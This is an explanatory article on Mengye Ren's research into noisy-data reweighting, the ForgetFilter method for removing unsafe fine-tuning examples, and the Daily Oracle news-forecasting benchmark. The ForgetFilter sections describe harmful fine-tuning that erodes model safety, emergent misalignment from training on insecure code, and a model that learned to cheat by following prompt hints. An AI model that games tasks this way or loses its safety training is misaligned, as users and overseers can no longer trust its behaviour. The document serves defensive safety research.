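# Mengye Ren on unsafe fine-tuning, forecasting evaluation and continual learning

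## Mengye Ren's career and early work on unreliable training data

Mengye Ren teaches computer science and data science at New York University, where he is an assistant professor and runs the Agentic Learning AI Lab. He works on machine learning systems that keep learning after their initial training. Most of the lab's papers are about memory, video and learning algorithms, but some bear quite directly on safety. Companies now release language models that customers train further on their own data, which may not have been checked. In *Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues, including David Madras, James Zou and Ren (2023), give the example of a business that builds a customer-service chatbot from its old chat logs. If the logs contain abuse, the chatbot will probably learn it. Ren also worked on how to test a model as the world changes,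 building Daily Oracle with Amelia (Hui) Dai and Ryan Teehan. The lab describes it as a benchmark that automatically turns daily news into questions and answers.

Ren did his PhD at the University of Toronto, where his advisers were Richard Zemel and Raquel Urtasun, according to the Agentic Learning AI Lab's page *Mengye Ren*. His doctorate overlapped with his work from 2017 to 2021 as a senior research scientist on self-driving vehicles, at Uber Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) and then at Waabi. The computer-science bibliography dblp dates his thesis, on learning from limited labelled data, to 2022. In March 2021, while still a student, he gave a talk at the University of Chicago that set out much of his later research programme. In the talk, *Steps Towards Making Machine Learning More Natural*, Ren (2021) objected that machine learning mostly succeeds by training once on a huge dataset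 and then being tested on similar data, whereas people pick up new concepts from a few examples as they go.

Ren then held a visiting post at Google Brain Toronto with Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research. This led to *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (2022), a paper with Simon Kornblith, Renjie Liao and Hinton on training networks without backpropagation, the standard algorithm that passes error signals backwards through a network's layers. Their method matched backpropagation on two small image datasets but not on larger problems. By then Ren was affiliated with NYU, where the lab opened in 2022. He aims to make machine learning "more natural and human-like", according to NYU's page *Mengye Ren*.

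### Some terms

A language model's first and longest stage of training uses an enormous body of text. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as the chat logs above. *Safety fine-tuning* uses examples of acceptable behaviour to make a model safe or restore its safety. Developers do it before release, and they may have to repeat it after training on a customer's data has made the model less safe.

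All of this training adjusts the same numbers, the network's parameters, so training on something new can overwrite what the network learned earlier. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Training on a customer's data can weaken the safety fine-tuning, and repeating the safety fine-tuning afterward can erase some of what the customer wanted the model to learn. A common remedy is *replay*, which means mixing old or trusted examples into the new training data. For instance, a developer might add a batch of harmless conversations to the customer's logs and train on both.

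A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date its training data ends. A model with a cutoff in June cannot have learned in training who won an election that November. Fine-tuning on newer text can bring the model up to date, but it may forget some of what it learned earlier.

The chat logs are also a *noisy dataset*, meaning training data that mixes useful examples with wrong or unsafe ones and has no labels to tell them apart. Ren had worked on this problem in photographs well before chatbots.

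### Learning to reweight examples

Ren wrote *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018) with Wenyuan Zeng, Bin Yang and Urtasun while all four were at Uber ATG and the University of Toronto, and they presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Stockholm. The paper deals with two faults in training data. In *class imbalance*, some categories hardly appear. A self-driving car's data, for example, is full of ordinary vehicles but has few of the ambulances and animals that the car must also recognise. In *label noise*, some of the labels are wrong, which is common when labelling is done cheaply. A large network can memorise wrong labels about as well as right ones, and it then does badly on new images.

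One old remedy is to give each training example a weight, so that some count for more than others. (These weights are separate from the network's parameters, which are also called weights.) Earlier methods mostly set the weight from the example's loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the label. But wrong labels and class imbalance require opposite rules. An example with a high loss should count for less if the problem is wrong labels, because its own label may be wrong, but for more if the problem is class imbalance, because it is often a rare and valuable case. If a dataset has both faults, the loss alone is not enough to determine which examples should count for more.

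Ren and colleagues concluded that the problem has no proper answer without a definition of good data. They therefore assumed a small clean set, with correct labels and balanced classes, alongside the large unreliable one. The best weights for the training examples are those that produce a network with the lowest loss on the clean set. Finding them exactly would require fully training a network for every candidate set of weights, which is impractical. The paper's contribution is an approximation that requires much less computation and picks new weights at each step of ordinary training.

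Let $\theta$ be the network's parameters, $f_i(\theta)$ the loss on training example $i$, and $G(\theta)$ the average loss on the clean examples. The gradient of a loss, written $\nabla$, is the direction of parameter change that raises the loss fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. One training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a small batch of training examples and a batch of clean ones.
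2. Write down a trial update in which each training example has an adjustable weight $\epsilon_i$ and $\alpha$ is the step size: $\hat\theta(\epsilon) = \theta - \alpha \sum_i \epsilon_i \nabla f_i(\theta)$.
3. Work out how the clean loss after the trial update, $G(\hat\theta(\epsilon))$, would change if each $\epsilon_i$ rose slightly from zero.
4. Give an example a positive weight if raising its $\epsilon_i$ would lower the clean loss. Set all other weights to zero.
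5. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one. If they are all zero, leave them so.
6. Go back to $\theta$ and make the real update with these weights.

Since every $\epsilon_i$ starts at zero, the trial update does not actually move the parameters anywhere. Only its derivative matters, and the chain rule gives that in one line:

$$\frac{\partial G(\hat\theta(\epsilon))}{\partial \epsilon_i}\Big|_{\epsilon=0} = -\alpha\, \nabla G(\theta)\cdot\nabla f_i(\theta)$$

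The dot is the dot product: multiply the two gradients component by component and add up. It is positive when they point broadly the same way and negative when they point broadly opposite ways. After steps 4 and 5 the weight is

$$w_i = \frac{\max(0,\ \nabla G\cdot\nabla f_i)}{\sum_j \max(0,\ \nabla G\cdot\nabla f_j)}$$

Suppose a network has two parameters, the gradient on the clean set is (1, 0), and three training examples have gradients (2, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −3). Their dot products with the clean gradient are 2, −1 and 1. Setting the negative product to zero and dividing each by the total, 3, gives weights of 2/3, 0 and 1/3. An equal-weight average of the three gradients would be (2/3, −2/3), which is as large across the clean gradient as along it. The weighted average is (5/3, −1/3), which is five times as large along the clean gradient as across it.

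The third example's gradient points mostly sideways, but the example still gets a third of the weight because a dot product grows with a gradient's length as well as its agreement in direction. If that gradient were ten times longer, (10, −30), the example's weight would rise to 5/6.

In a simple layered network, the dot product of a clean example's gradient and a training example's gradient is a sum over layers. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two examples' inputs to that layer by the similarity of their error signals. A cat photograph labelled "dog" looks much like the clean cat photographs, but the wrong label makes its error signal push the network the other way. The product is therefore negative, and the example gets a weight of zero. Ren and colleagues did not allow negative weights, which would train the network to get an example wrong, because they tend to make training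 unstable.

They also proved that, with a small enough step size, the clean loss never rises from one step to the next and training approaches a point where the gradient of that loss is zero. The proof applies to the weights before normalisation and assumes that every step uses the whole clean set. It also mistakenly bounds the squared length of a sum of vectors by the sum of their squared lengths, which is false in general. Correcting this reduces the permitted step size by a factor of the batch size, but the conclusion still holds. The theorem covers only loss on the clean set, so the network's performance on new images has to be tested by experiment.

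### The tests

To test the method on class imbalance, Ren and colleagues trained a small network to tell fours from nines, using 5,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Most of the images were nines. The clean set was ten of these images, balanced between the two digits, so the method used no extra data. They compared it with the usual alternatives: weighting each class by its rarity, drawing balanced batches, keeping only the hardest examples of the common class, and weighting at random. At a ratio of 200 to 1, which leaves about 25 fours in the dataset, the method's error rate rose by only around 2%, averaged over ten runs, while the other methods did far worse.

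The label-noise tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, with 40% of the labels corrupted. In the "uniform" version, a wrong label could be any other class, and the clean set had 1,000 images. In the "background" version, all the wrong labels pointed to a single class, as happens when annotators overlook an object and leave it in the background, and the clean set had ten images per class. The background version is harsher than it sounds, because if 40% of the images in each of the other nine CIFAR-10 classes are relabeled as background, nearly four in five images with that label are wrong.

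Test accuracy, in percent:

| Training method | Uniform, CIFAR-10 | Uniform, CIFAR-100 | Background, CIFAR-10 | Background, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 46.64 | 9.94 | 15.90 | 8.06 |
| Ordinary training | 67.97 | 50.66 | 59.54 | 37.82 |
| Random weights | 86.06 | 58.01 | 69.51 | 36.56 |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning on clean images | 78.66 | 54.52 | 82.82 | 54.23 |
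| Learned weights | 86.92 | 61.34 | 86.73 | 59.30 |

The learned weights scored highest in every column, but random weights did surprisingly well on CIFAR-10 with uniform label noise. They beat every earlier method in the comparison, and with fine-tuning on the clean images they reached 86.55%, within the margin of error of the learned weights. Ren and colleagues suspected that random weighting keeps a network from memorising the noise, and that this is enough when the wrong labels are spread evenly, because the right label is still the most common one for each kind of image. The uniform-noise result is therefore weak evidence that using gradients to choose the weights helps.

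The background columns are better evidence, because random weights fail there. Even so, the fair comparison is with methods that were also fine-tuned on the clean images. The best of these reached 85.98% on CIFAR-10, less than a point behind Ren and colleagues' method and again within the margins of error. On CIFAR-100 the best reached 55.75%, about three and a half points behind, which is well outside the margins. Ren and colleagues also examined the weights on images the network had never seen, and found that most of the mislabelled ones had weights at or near zero. When they raised the background noise from zero to 50%, their method's accuracy fell by 6% and that of ordinary training by more than 40%. With no noise, ordinary training was slightly better.

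### Cost, the clean set and later work

Each step needs a pass over the training batch, a pass over the clean batch, another pass to differentiate through the trial update, and the real update. Ren and colleagues put the total at about three times the normal training time. They considered the extra time worthwhile because the method saves users a lot of trial-and-error tuning.

The clean set can be very small. In the background test on CIFAR-10, cutting it to 15 images reduced accuracy by only about 2%, and using more than 100 brought no further gain. Plain fine-tuning on the clean images needed around 1,000 of them to reach similar accuracy. But the clean set has to be right, because the method has no other standard for which examples are good. If a useful example's gradient has nothing in common with those of the clean examples, it gets no weight, just like a harmful one. ForgetFilter,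 which Zhao and colleagues later proposed for language models, also depends on a trusted set of safe examples.

Others soon built on the idea. Jun Shu and colleagues' Meta-Weight-Net (2019) uses a clean set to learn a general rule that turns an example's loss into a weight, and *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) groups the two methods into one family and develops theory for it. Scale limited wider use of both methods. According to *DataFlex* (2026), a framework for selecting and weighting language-model training data, they laid foundations but suited classification at moderate scale, and the computation needed to produce a signal for every example grows with the model and the dataset. Some newer methods for language models use signals that take less computation, such as the loss itself or an example's similarity to a trusted set.

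Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) returned to using gradients in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*. They too start from a small, high-quality set, but they differentiate through the training process to learn a rule for weighting examples. The rule carries over to new examples and from small models to much larger ones. They mainly apply it to reward models, which score a language model's answers according to human preferences and so help shape its behaviour. The learned weights improved accuracy on unseen data and made a mixture of human and machine-made judgements more effective than either kind alone.

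## ForgetFilter: finding unsafe training examples by what a model forgets

Companies that sell fine-tuning usually train their model on a dataset the customer uploads, then host the result. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, that some customers upload harmful examples on purpose, but more often they haven't checked their data or have no way to check it. In the survey's tests on Llama 2, increasing the amount of harmful data made the model's answers more harmful but hardly changed its accuracy on the customer's task, so a customer who tested only that task wouldn't notice the problem.

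Repeating the safety fine-tuning afterward is the obvious repair, but it risks damaging what the customer wanted the model to learn. Huang and colleagues also point out that the safety dataset is too large to go through again for every customer. In a paper posted in December 2023 and presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024, Zhao and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning makes a model forget unsafe examples more than other examples. Their method, ForgetFilter, uses this difference to find and remove the unsafe examples.

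### Measuring what a model forgets

Zhao and colleagues used three kinds of unsafe data: bias (answers that rely on stereotypes about social groups), toxicity (abusive language) and harmfulness (answers that help with dangerous requests). They mixed the unsafe examples with safe ones and with unrelated examples from ordinary tasks. Their models ranged from GPT-2 M (about 355 million parameters) to LLaMA-7B (about 7 billion).

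They measured forgetting with ROUGE-1, a score from 0 to 1 for how many single words two texts share. Suppose a training example consists of a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$. Let $M_1(x)$ be the model's reply after fine-tuning on the noisy dataset, and $M_2(x)$ its reply after further training on safe examples. The forgetting rate is the fall in the score:

$$\text{forgetting rate} = \text{ROUGE-1}(M_1(x),\,y) - \text{ROUGE-1}(M_2(x),\,y)$$

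Suppose a company's chat logs contain the rude line "You typed the wrong address, so stop wasting my time." After training on the logs, the model repeats the line exactly and scores 1. After training on polite conversations, it replies to the same prompt with "Sorry about the wrong address, I will correct it now." Each reply has ten words and they share three ("the", "wrong" and "address"), so the score falls to 0.3 and the forgetting rate is 0.7. If the model still repeats a harmless line about delivery times word for word, that line's forgetting rate is 0.

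ROUGE-1 measures word overlap rather than meaning, so a polite reply that the model rephrases completely counts as forgotten, while an insult it repeats with one word missing counts as mostly remembered.

Unsafe examples had the highest forgetting rates for all three kinds of data. When the safe examples dealt with toxicity, the average forgetting rate for toxic examples was about 60%. The gap between unsafe and other examples grew with model size. GPT-2 M showed no gap, so a filter based on forgetting could not tell them apart. The trend is encouraging for larger models, although a 7-billion-parameter model is small by current standards.

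A short calculation suggests why the gap appears. Let $f_i$ be the loss on one noisy example, $G$ the average loss on the safe examples, and $\alpha$ the step size. One small step of safe training changes the loss on the noisy example by approximately

$$f_i(\theta-\alpha\nabla G)-f_i(\theta)\approx-\alpha\,\nabla G\cdot\nabla f_i$$

If the two gradients point in opposite directions, the loss on the example rises and the model starts to forget it. Ren's earlier reweighting method used the same dot product of gradients to weight examples. A rude reply conflicts directly with polite replies to similar prompts, whereas a cooking recipe has little to do with either. The calculation is only a rough guide because it covers one small step, while ForgetFilter measures forgetting in the words the model generates after many steps.

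### The algorithm

Zhao and colleagues turn the forgetting rate into a filter in five steps.

1. Fine-tune the released model on the whole noisy dataset.
2. Have it answer every prompt in that dataset, and score each answer against the training text.
3. Fine-tune it on safe examples for 1,000 steps.
4. Have it answer the prompts again, calculate the forgetting rates, and remove every example whose rate is above 0.1.
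5. Go back to the released model and fine-tune it on the examples that remain.

The model from steps 1 to 4 is only a diagnostic tool, and the customer never receives it. The customer's model starts afresh in step 5, so it is never trained on the removed examples and doesn't go through the safety fine-tuning that could erase useful skills.

The threshold is so strict that two newly wrong words in a ten-word reply are enough to remove the example, so the filter will probably discard some good data. The method also requires three rounds of fine-tuning, compared with one for ordinary customisation, and generates an answer to every prompt twice.

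ForgetFilter also needs quite a lot of safe data. The main experiments used 7,000 safe examples and 5,000 noisy ones, though 3,000 safe examples worked nearly as well. The earlier reweighting method worked with as few as ten clean images. But a provider could collect the safe examples once and use them for many customers.

### Results

In the toxicity test, Zhao and colleagues measured a toxicity score of 0.45 with no defence. Instructing the model in its prompt to avoid toxic answers (self-correction) lowered the score to 0.29, and ForgetFilter lowered it to 0.11. ForgetFilter also did better than replay, which leaves the unsafe examples in the customer's data.

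The bias test shows why a provider might prefer filtering to a second round of safety fine-tuning. Zhao and colleagues scored the customer's task with F1, which here measures how well the model's answers match the correct ones. The model scored 82.4 without any defence, 75.7 after safety fine-tuning, and 83.1 with ForgetFilter. The drop after safety fine-tuning is substantial. ForgetFilter's 0.7-point gain is too small to mean much, but the filter evidently didn't hurt performance on the task.

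Zhao and colleagues also tested how well ForgetFilter picks out unsafe examples when they make up 25%, 50% or 75% of the dataset. They again used F1, which here combines precision (the share of removed examples that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe examples that are removed). Even a useless filter's F1 rises with the proportion of unsafe data. If "unsafe" is the positive class (the one the filter should find), a filter that removes everything scores 40, 67 and 86 at the three levels. At 75% unsafe data, ForgetFilter scored 73.4 on harmfulness, well below the 86 from removing everything.

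A fairly good filter could score 73.4 by removing 58% of the unsafe examples and no safe ones. But removing 72% of the dataset at random would give about the same score, so F1 alone can't show whether ForgetFilter beat chance. Even if it removed no safe examples, about 56% of the examples left for the final training would be unsafe.

If "safe" is the positive class instead, a filter that keeps everything scores 40 at this level, far below 73.4. Separate precision and recall figures would make the result much easier to judge.

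### When the safe examples are the wrong kind

ForgetFilter depends on safe examples that match the problem in the noisy dataset. When Zhao and colleagues tried it on toxic data with safe examples that dealt with bias, the forgetting rate for toxic examples fell from about 60% to about 19%. The rate was 20.6% for unrelated examples and 7.3% for nontoxic ones.

The averages for toxic and unrelated examples are both above the 0.1 threshold, so the filter would remove much of the customer's useful data along with the toxic examples. Raising the threshold wouldn't fix this, because the model forgets the unrelated examples at least as readily as the toxic ones. A plausible reason, based on the gradient calculation, is that unbiased answers about social groups conflict with insults no more than with other examples.

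A provider therefore has to know what is wrong with a dataset before filtering it. It could combine several kinds of safe examples, but it would still have to think of those kinds in advance. For example, the chatbot company might collect polite conversations and overlook bad medical advice in its logs.

### Other defences for mixed data

The simplest alternative is a moderation model, which classifies text as harmful or harmless. Huang and colleagues tested one that missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly removed 3.64% of harmless ones. At that rate, about 190 of 2,500 harmful examples would get through. If "unsafe" is the positive class in Zhao and colleagues' test, ForgetFilter must have missed at least 23% of the harmful examples at the 75% level. The two tests used different data, but a moderation model takes much less computation and is an obvious baseline for any filter of this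 kind.

A moderation model checks only the content of examples, though, so it can miss harmless-looking data that weakens a model's safety when used for training. The effect varies a lot between models. In *DataShield* (2026), Qwen2.5 became much less safe after training on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset, while Llama 3 showed no obvious drop.

Several later filters are therefore based on how an example affects the model. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) estimates how much each training example raises the chance that the model will produce known unsafe text. This requires a collection of unsafe examples, whereas ForgetFilter requires safe ones. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies a similar idea to Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset. It compares the gradient of each training example with those of 43,469 unsafe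 responses and removes the 20% of training examples with the most similar gradients.

*DataShield* also removes a fixed 20%. A fixed share is easy to apply, but it doesn't adjust to how much of the dataset is unsafe. If 75% of the examples are unsafe, removing 20% leaves at least about 69% of the remainder unsafe, even with a perfect ranking. ForgetFilter's threshold can remove more from a worse dataset. In *DataShield*'s tests, filters that used the model's internal representations did best, yet some models still ended up much less safe than before fine-tuning.

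Other filters need less labelled data or learn the selection directly. *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) uses each example's position in the model's embedding space, where text is represented as numbers, because harmful examples tend to lie farther from the centre. SEAL is closer to Ren's reweighting work. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), it learns to rank a customer's examples by safety and gives more weight to the safe ones. Huang and colleagues' table of 38 selected defences includes both methods but not ForgetFilter.

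Unlike ForgetFilter, *Surgery* (2026) assumes that a provider can't separate harmful examples from benign ones, and changes the training instead. One such change is to freeze the layers that matter most for refusing harmful requests. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested this with 100 training examples. When five were harmful, the model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, compared with at most 10% without freezing. When 15 were harmful, it refused only 8% to 14%. Freezing may help when a customer's data contains a few harmful examples, but Zhao and colleagues' datasets contained far more.

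Replay has also improved. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) mixes in a small number of safety examples, chosen to favour refusals and cover a wide range of topics, whereas earlier versions added many at random. *Lisa* (2024) alternates between safety data and customer data within a single fine-tuning run. Adding a filter raised Lisa's average score for safety and task accuracy combined from 64.8 to 70.3, so a provider can reasonably use both filtering and replay.

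### Whether unsafe behaviour comes back

Filtering matters more if later safety fine-tuning can't undo the damage from unsafe examples. Zhao and colleagues tested this with interleaved training, which alternates sessions on the noisy dataset with sessions on safe examples. A company that keeps updating its chatbot with new logs might train it in a similar way. Each safe session reduced the model's bias, but the bias returned immediately in the next noisy session and grew as the sessions went on. ForgetFilter worked better because it left the model fewer biased examples to relearn.

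This suggests that safety fine-tuning suppresses what the model has learned without erasing it. Research on models' internal workings also suggests this. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-Tuning?*, Jain and colleagues (2024) found that safety fine-tuning makes minimal changes to a network's weights, and that these changes separate unsafe inputs from safe ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such research, cites the description of safety fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Conversely, a model that has started to give harmful answers may still hold information about which requests are harmful, according to *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026).

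In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how long the repair lasts. They trained an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on insecure code until 29.5% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Safety fine-tuning brought this down to 3.83%. Further training on the insecure code then raised it to 7.21% after 2,000 examples and 14.82% after 18,000. The misalignment returned much more gradually than the bias did in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, and only to about half its level before safety fine-tuning.

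PEARL, the method He and colleagues developed, kept the rate below 2% throughout. It starts the model partway through a misaligned answer and rewards it for recovering, which trains it to get out of bad answers as well as avoid them. But in a separate test, in which a smaller model had learned to cheat by following hints in the prompt, ordinary safety fine-tuning lasted longer than PEARL when the model went through 2,000 more examples of cheating.

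A relapse is easy to misread without a control. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) trained models to stop following misleading cues in prompts, then fine-tuned them on harmless instructions. The models followed cues more often afterward, but so did the original model without the corrective training. After subtracting the original model's increase, the paper found no clear relapse for any method on Gemma, Google's open model.

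The fast relearning in Zhao and colleagues' result also doesn't by itself show that the model retained any bias. A model that learns bias quickly the first time will learn it quickly the second time, even if it has forgotten everything in between. The growth in bias from session to session is stronger evidence of retention, because a model that had fully lost the bias should end each noisy session about where it ended the first.

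The kind of later training also matters. Ung and colleagues (2024) found in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* that models forget more of their safety training when task training follows it than they forget of the task when safety training comes second. But in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), most of the safety gains survived later training for helpfulness. That training didn't deliberately teach unsafe behaviour, so it was a milder test than training on the noisy dataset again.

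*Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (2025) found that models also forget safety examples unevenly during harmful fine-tuning. Some examples are consistently more likely to be forgotten than others, regardless of the proportion of harmful data. The method gives these examples more attention in the original safety training, while ForgetFilter uses uneven forgetting to decide which examples to remove.

If fine-tuning mostly covers up what a model already knows, keeping unsafe material out from the start would be safer. Zhao and colleagues suggested extending ForgetFilter to pretraining, the first stage of training, and other filtering methods have since worked well there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes 6.9-billion-parameter models, trained on filtered data, that resisted 10,000 steps of later training on hazardous material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026)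 found that filtering pretraining data becomes more effective as models grow. Those researchers used classifiers to choose what to remove, whereas ForgetFilter would have to train on the entire corpus, generate text for every example twice, and then train again from the beginning. That would probably take far too much compute for a large model.

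## Daily Oracle: testing language models with forecasting questions from daily news

A language model goes out of date after its knowledge cutoff. Most benchmarks can't measure this because their questions are fixed and take no account of time. Once the questions and answers are online, they can also end up in the training data of newer models, which may then score well from memory. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) introduces Daily Oracle, a benchmark designed to avoid both problems. Its daily questions test whether a model can predict events that have just happened. Comparing a model's accuracy from month to month measures temporal generalization, which is how well the model performs on material from after its training period.

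### How an article becomes a question

Daily Oracle uses six articles a day from CBS News, CNBC, CNN, Forbes and NPR, three picked at random and three from the day's biggest stories. One article, from 6 May 2024, reported that Minnesota legislators had agreed on minimum pay for rideshare drivers, and that Uber and Lyft planned to leave if the proposal became law. Language models turn each article into questions in four steps.

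1. A model summarises the article and picks out the new event it reports. Articles that report nothing new go no further.
2. A stronger model writes four questions, as if for someone living a week or a month earlier. Two are true/false, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and two are open. One question from the Minnesota article was how Uber and Lyft would respond if the rules became law by May 2024. The answer was that they would plan to leave the market.
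3. The stronger model adds three false choices to each open question, which makes it multiple choice. Here they were that the companies would stay and adjust their prices, help develop another kind of service, or reduce their services without leaving.
4. A model gives each question 0, 1 or 2 points on seven criteria. Questions with at least 13 of the 14 points enter the benchmark.

The criteria are that the article supports the answer, that nobody could have known the answer before publication, that the public would care about the question, and that the question concerns objective facts, names a clear time, doesn't give away later news, and doesn't make the answer obvious through its wording. For example, one question fails because it asks when "newly discovered" children's drawings at Pompeii will go on display, and nobody knew about the drawings until the article appeared.

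The Minnesota question shows how hard it is to tell what people could have known. Uber had threatened to leave the state over a similar bill in May 2023, so anyone following the story could have made a good guess. The "correct" answer also records only what the companies said they would do.

Six articles a day could yield 24 questions, of which an average of 17.2 remained after filtering. Dai and colleagues analysed 16,783 true/false and 14,727 multiple-choice questions from January 2020 to December 2024.

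### What the models could see

Dai and colleagues tested eight models in three settings. In the first, a model had no documents and answered from what it had learned in training. In the second, it also received five articles retrieved from a news archive, all published no later than a set date and before the day the answer was published. In the third, it received the source article itself, so the question tested reading comprehension rather than forecasting.

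Mixtral-8x7B wrongly guessed on the Minnesota question that the companies would reduce their services when it had no documents. It chose the right answer when it had five articles from before March 2024, two of them about the 2023 dispute, and also when it had the source article.

The models ranged from the small Gemma 2 2B to GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much stronger models have since replaced all of them, so their scores are out of date, but the scores are still useful as evidence of how a model's performance changes over time when nobody updates it.

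### The decline

Over the period, average accuracy without documents fell from 64.68% to 50.74% on true/false questions and from 58.30% to 51.69% on multiple choice. Dai and colleagues report drops of 21.55% and 11.33%, which are relative to the starting accuracy. The absolute drops are 13.9 and 6.6 percentage points. The plain-language summary of *Are LLMs Prescient?* gives "about 22%" and 11% without making clear that these are relative drops.

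Refusals partly explain why the score on true/false questions was only 50.74%, close to what guessing would produce. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B declined to answer roughly 10% to 30% of these questions, often saying they couldn't predict the future, and Dai and colleagues counted each refusal as an error. From 2020 to 2024, the average score of those two models fell from 57.7% to 38.5%, while that of the other six fell from 66.7% to 57.2%. If Mixtral refused 28% of the questions in 2024, which is near the top of its range, its score of 36% would mean that half of the answers it did give were right. The decline remained when Dai and colleagues left refusals out, so refusals account for only part of it.

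Retrieval helped some models. Mixtral did better as the articles became more recent, but Llama 3 8B could do worse with articles that predated its training data than with no articles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did worse with retrieved articles, perhaps because irrelevant ones interfered with its existing knowledge. Accuracy still declined over time whatever date limit Dai and colleagues set for the articles.

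### Recall or forecasting?

A question tests recall if its answer was published before the model's knowledge cutoff. Claude's cutoff was April 2024, so 52 of the 60 months in its results mostly test recall. The headline declines in performance therefore combine gaps in recall, from forgetting or patchy learning, with worse forecasting.

Dai and colleagues therefore compared the yearly change in accuracy before and after each cutoff. Five of the eight models had a published cutoff. The table gives their average change from a year earlier, in percent:

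| Model | Cutoff | True/false, before | True/false, after | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | −4.77 | −12.41 | −6.26 | −11.78 |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | −5.83 | −1.96 | −4.23 | −18.54 |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | −4.33 | −3.43 | +0.14 | −0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | −1.95 | −6.50 | −2.21 | −1.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | −1.41 | −3.68 | −4.46 | −4.07 |

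The decline is steeper after the cutoff in only six of the ten comparisons, and for GPT-3.5 on multiple choice the difference is tiny. Dai and colleagues emphasise GPT-4's fall of 18.54%, which is the largest in the table and far from typical.

An average over all months should lie between the averages for the months before and after the cutoff, but in six of the ten comparisons it doesn't. GPT-3.5's overall change on multiple choice, for instance, was −3.08%, far below both of its figures in the table. The before-and-after figures must therefore use a different calculation from the overall ones, and it would be unwise to rely on them heavily.

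The yearly scores are a better test because all the models answered the same questions. On multiple choice, GPT-4 lost 10.4 points from 2022 to 2023, the year its training data ended, while Claude lost 5.0. From 2023 to 2024, the year Claude's data ended, Claude lost 7.5 points and GPT-4 lost 4.7. Harder questions alone can't easily explain why each model's score fell faster around its own cutoff. On true/false questions, the pattern holds for Claude but not for GPT-4, whose score hardly changed from 2022 to 2023. The cutoff effect is probably real, at least in the stronger models, but Daily Oracle's results don't establish it for models in general.

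### Did the questions get harder?

With the source article in the prompt, most models reached around 90% accuracy, so the questions are generally answerable. But accuracy still drifted downward over the years in most of them. Dai and colleagues put this down to outdated representations, meaning that a model's internal picture of people, organisations and language no longer fits recent text. They conclude that models need continual pretraining on new material, though they didn't test whether it would stop the decline. (Ren's group works on such methods separately.)

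Another possibility is that the questions or articles changed. Dai and colleagues show that the mix of topics stayed fairly stable, but the later questions could still have more errors in the answer key or more confusing false choices. Either would lower scores even when the model is given the article.

Accuracy began to fall faster around September 2021 in all the models, especially on multiple-choice questions, although most of their knowledge cutoffs were much later. Dai and colleagues suspect that training datasets contain more text from before that date. However, September 2021 is also the cutoff of GPT-3.5, which summarised the articles and filtered the questions for nearly the whole period. Having an event in its training data may have changed whether GPT-3.5 rated that event as predictable. This is only a guess, but rebuilding some of the early questions with another model would test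 it. The switch to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini in October 2024 came too late to explain the earlier decline.

A simpler check would be to give the whole dataset, with source articles, to a model trained on data from well after 2024. If its accuracy also fell between the 2020 questions and the 2024 questions, the questions or articles would be the likely cause, because outdated representations couldn't explain the decline.

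### How good are the questions?

Four people scored a sample of 60 questions on the seven criteria. Their agreement averaged 0.26 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It was only 0.02 on whether someone could have answered the question before publication.

Kappa can be low even when people mostly agree, if nearly every question gets the same score. That may explain the 0.11 for correctness of answers, where the human consensus matched the filter's score 96.67% of the time. For early answerability the match was 83.33%, so the kappa of 0.02 doesn't mean the scores were random. Still, it's worrying that people had so much trouble applying this criterion consistently, because it separates a forecast from a question about old news.

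*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) criticises Daily Oracle on other grounds. News reports cover what happened and rarely mention what didn't, so questions generated from them are biased toward events that occurred. One question in the dataset is whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. The answer is yes, but nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand, and a sensible forecaster would have said no. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset is too specific in this way, though they admit that the judgement is subjective. Dai and colleagues acknowledge the bias, but their "no" questions correct it only partly, because a model has to invent them from the same articles.

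Paleka and colleagues also tested whether a model could guess the answers from the wording alone. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier Daily Oracle questions and tested it on later ones without any documents. They report about 80% accuracy, but the main text says this was on yes/no questions and the appendix says it was on four-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. DeBERTa couldn't have known the events, so it must have picked up patterns in how the questions and answers were written. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best yearly average on multiple choice was 77.67%, though it wasn't trained on the questions. When Paleka and colleagues rebuilt the question-generation process with a newer model and better prompts, the classifier's accuracy on four-choice questions fell to 55%, still more than twice chance.

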